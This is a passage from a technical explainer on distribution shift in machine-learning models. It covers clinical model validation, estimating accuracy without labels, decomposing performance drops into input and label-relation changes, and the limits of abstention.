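A drop in AUC can come from overfitting, distribution shift or both. Researchers can measure overfitting alone by using the bootstrap on patients from one hospital. They draw many samples from these patients, allowing repeats, refit the model on each sample, and measure how much better it does on that sample than on the full dataset. *Development and internal validation of a nomogram to predict perioperative hypothermia* reports an AUC of 0.794 on the training patients and 0.776 after subtracting the average gap,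 so overfitting had raised the AUC by about 0.018.

The drop was much larger for a model that diagnoses appendicitis in children. Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, trained it on 430 patients in Regensburg and tested it on 301 in Düsseldorf. The AUC of their best model was 0.96 in Regensburg and 0.85 in Düsseldorf. The Regensburg figure comes from cross-validation, which tests the model only on held-out patients, so ordinary overfitting can explain little of the difference.

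Many shifts between the two hospitals could explain it. Doctors in Düsseldorf were more likely to refer children whose diagnosis was already fairly clear, and 76% of the patients there had appendicitis, compared with 57% in Regensburg. Many ultrasound findings were also missing from one hospital's records or the other's.

The labels may have mattered too. For children who had surgery, the label came from examining the removed tissue. For the others, it came from a rule based on two clinical scores and the diameter of the appendix. The model received all three as inputs, so it could learn the rule easily. About 62% of the Regensburg children had no surgery, compared with 20% in Düsseldorf, so the Regensburg labels were probably easier to predict.

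Adding 80% of the Düsseldorf patients to the training set raised the AUC there to only 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Either 240 local patients were too few, or the Düsseldorf records don't contain enough information to do much better. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend also reporting the score of a model trained only on the new hospital's data, as a rough upper limit on what is achievable there.

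Overfitting and shift are harder to separate in *The MAGENTA Model for Individual Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality* (Morasert, Tanksinmankhong and colleagues, 2026). The model predicts deaths among patients admitted with a flare-up of chronic lung disease. On 938 later admissions to the same Thai hospital, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and it predicted a third more deaths than occurred. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted differences in risk are the right size, was 0.536. This means that if the model predicted that one patient's odds of dying were 7.4 times another's, the real ratio was about 2.9.

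Morasert and colleagues attribute the low slope to overfitting, which makes predictions too extreme, but the slope would also fall if the predictors had become less informative. In the original data, patients who died had a higher average temperature on admission than those who survived (37.4 °C against 37.1 °C). In the later data, the difference was only 0.1 °C and not statistically significant. The original difference could have been partly luck, or the relation between temperature and death could have changed. The model has just seven predictors and the original data included 101 deaths, so overfitting alone would rarely be this severe, and some of the decline is probably due to shift.

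*Differentiating Fat-Poor Angiomyolipoma from Renal Cell Carcinoma Using Contrast-Enhanced CT* (2026), on a model for kidney tumours, also reports a slope below 1 at a new hospital and mentions both explanations.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) describes two simple models for detecting heart murmurs. Their AUCs were 0.670 and 0.690 on held-out recordings from the original source, but 0.305 and 0.324 on one external dataset. A model that had only memorised noise would rank new patients at random and score about 0.5. Scores this far below 0.5 suggest that a feature the models relied on had the opposite relation to murmurs in the new data.

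The drop can also be small. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* (2026), a model fitted to data from 1,782 patients at four hospitals had an AUC of 0.769 on its training data and 0.753 when tested on each hospital in turn after training on the other three. The difference of 0.016 includes the effects of both overfitting and shift.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

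Labels from a new hospital can take months to collect, but the inputs are often available immediately. Several methods estimate accuracy on these inputs from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. The simplest uses the average confidence as the estimate.

A better version sets a threshold first. If the model is right on 90% of validation images, the developer finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of all validation images, say 0.7. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 78% of the new images, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

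Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement between models instead. They found that when the accuracies of neural networks on familiar and unfamiliar data follow a line, so do the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer, and the two lines nearly coincide. Nobody needs labels to see whether two networks agree, so a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Take several networks and measure each one's accuracy on labelled familiar data.
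2. For every pair, measure how often the two agree on the familiar inputs and on the new ones.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
4. If the points lie close to the line, estimate each network's accuracy on the new data from

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

On the CIFAR-10 replication, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original images, it estimates 88.6% accuracy on the new ones. The true accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.9%.

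The next table shows the average error of three methods, in percentage points. The agreement column uses a refined version of the procedure that also accounts for how often each network agrees with the others on the new data.

| New data | $R^2$ of agreement line | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 replication | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a second replication | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
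| FMoW satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

A developer can see from a low $R^2$ that the estimate shouldn't be trusted, a check that the confidence methods lack. The check isn't perfect, because the estimation error on CIFAR-10.2 was almost 4 points despite a nearly perfect line. The method works only for neural networks, since the agreement line and the accuracy line don't match for other models, such as random forests. A developer with a single network can use copies saved at different points in its training, though the errors are slightly larger.

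Labelling a random sample of images is another way to estimate a network's accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 replication, if the true accuracy is 90%, it would take about 470 labelled images to match the agreement method's average error of 1.1 points, so the method saves a lot of labelling. On Camelyon17, for a network with 70% accuracy, about 45 labelled images would do as well as the agreement method.

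### When every method misses the failure

All these methods can fail completely when models share a shortcut. For example, a model that classifies cows and camels by background alone might be 95% confident about every picture, both in training and in use. Its estimated accuracy then stays at 95% while its real accuracy falls to 10%. Comparing it with a second model that also relies on the background doesn't reveal the problem, because the two agree on every picture.

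No method that uses only the inputs can detect a pure concept shift, such as a different definition of pneumonia at a new hospital.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of this kind on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The correlation is 1 when a method puts the models in the right order and −1 when it reverses the order. The table shows three of the better methods. One of them, COTT, compares the model's predicted labels on the new data with the true labels in the validation data. The last column shows how many of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7.

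| Shifted test set | Agreement | Confidence threshold | COTT | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.88 | 1 |
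| CelebA, worst group | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods do well on artificial corruptions, the main test in earlier studies, but badly on the three datasets with known spurious correlations. Yu and colleagues suggest that confident mistakes cause the poor results. For example, ordinarily trained networks tend to be highly confident that blond men in CelebA are not blond.

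COTT's strongly negative results probably have another cause. Each of these three test sets contains a single group, so all its images have the same correct label. A model that gets them all right predicts only one label, unlike the mixture of labels in the validation data, so COTT gives it a poor score. This doesn't explain why the other two methods failed. When Yu and colleagues tested these two and three others on single classes of PACS, where there is no strong spurious correlation, the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79.

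### Attributing a drop to its causes

Once a developer has some labelled cases from the target, they can investigate why the model does worse there. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts employment from census data. Its predictions are correct for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because more people there are of kinds whose employment is hard to predict, or because similar people have different chances of being employed there.

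To separate these causes, Cai and colleagues compare the model's error in the two places on the same mixture of inputs. They use a shared distribution $S$ that favours inputs common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of input $x$ in the source and the target, then

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's error rates on input $x$ in the source and in the target. The total increase in error is

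$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The middle term is the part due to a changed $P(y|x)$, and the outer two are due to changed inputs.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 80% of the source population is young, compared with 30% of the target population. The model is wrong on 5% of young people and 20% of old people in the source, and on 10% and 25% in the target. Its overall error rate rises from 8% to 20.5%, or by 12.5 points. The shared distribution is 58% young, which makes the three terms 3.2, 5.0 and 4.3 points. The first and third terms add up to the 7.5 points due to the change in ages, and the second is the 5 points due to the changed relation.

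With real data, the weights come from a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. The method requires enough labelled target cases to evaluate a model, which is fewer than training one would require.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this decomposition to build WhyShift, a benchmark of real shifts in tabular data, mostly between American states. They examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The paper's introduction gives a changed $P(y|x)$ as the main cause in 80% of these pairs, while a later passage gives 87.2% as the share in which it caused over half of the drop. The next table gives seven examples. Its last column shows how closely accuracy in the target follows accuracy in the source across 22 methods with many settings.

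| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to changed $P(y\mid x)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
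| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly old | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last shift is synthetic, made by resampling Californians by age. Accuracy on the line, the correlation between source and target accuracy, is clearly weaker where $P(y|x)$ changes, so choosing the model with the best source accuracy is riskier there. The 80% figure covers only pairs with large drops in performance, mostly moves from one place to another, so it isn't an estimate for all shifts in tabular data.

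Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the reason. Suppose that in every state, 80% of managers in cities earn above some threshold, compared with 40% of managers in the countryside. If three quarters of one state's managers live in cities and only a quarter of another's do, then 70% of managers in the first state and 50% in the second earn above the threshold. $P(y|x)$ therefore differs between the states if $x$ includes people's jobs but not whether they live in a city, and is the same if $x$ includes both. This problem should be less common with photographs, which usually show what their label depends on.

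### Choosing a remedy

If changed inputs cause most of the drop, reweighting the existing training data may be enough, as long as the data include the inputs that became more common. If the data lack those inputs, the developer has to collect labeled examples of them. In the example with young and old people, reweighting addresses only the 7.5 points due to age, and it may not recover all of them, because old people may be harder for any model to predict.

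If $P(y|x)$ has changed, the developer needs new labels from the target, or new features that make the relation stable again. Because labels are expensive, Liu and colleagues looked for the people for whom $P(y|x)$ differs most between California and Puerto Rico. They fitted a model to each place, weighting both towards the shared distribution, and trained a small decision tree to predict where the models disagree. The tree picked out college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. They suggest collecting labels for such people first, though they present this as an illustration rather than a rigorous test.

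Researchers can sometimes add features without running a new survey. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) uses a language model to encode each row of a table together with background information about the place, which may stand in for missing variables. The paper tests this method on 7,650 source-target pairs.

In the WhyShift comparison, changing the algorithm was a less dependable remedy. The methods' ranking varied from one shift to another, and distributionally robust methods were very sensitive to their settings. A small labelled validation set from the target distribution helped considerably.

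### Refusing to answer

A model can also pass difficult cases to a person instead of answering. Usually, it abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Another rule is to abstain when an input's internal features are far from those of all the training examples. Both rules can catch obvious novelties, such as a photograph of a giraffe given to a model trained only on cows and camels.

Familiar clues in an unfamiliar combination are more dangerous. Suppose a model has learned from the original training pictures to use shape and background as well as possible. Its confidence is 99% when the two clues agree and 83% when they disagree, and it abstains below 90%.

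| | Training distribution | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it always answers | 95% | 10% |
| Share of pictures it answers | 77% | 26% |
| Accuracy on those pictures | 99% | 31% |

Abstaining prevents most of the model's errors after deployment, but the model is still wrong on more than two thirds of the pictures it labels, and it gives every label 99% confidence. The confident errors on blond men in CelebA suggest that models also make confident mistakes on real photographs.

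Measuring unfamiliarity instead of confidence can also mislead, because a model can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have missed the drop in accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images, because a network could barely tell them from the old ones. It could also miss goal misgeneralisation, since an agent may see only familiar objects in a level where the coin has moved. On Camelyon17, frozen ImageNet features worked well at the new hospital even though they revealed where each image came from, so a detector could have referred thousands of images to a pathologist that the model could handle.

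Monitoring many inputs together can reveal changes that no single input does. In the cow-and-camel example, the clues disagree on 23% of training pictures, so one such picture isn't unusual, but after deployment they disagree on 74%. A developer who tracked how often the model abstained would notice the jump within a few dozen pictures, without any labels, and could then label a sample to check whether accuracy had fallen. If only $P(y|x)$ had changed, the abstention rate would stay the same, so detecting that change would require labeling samples regularly.
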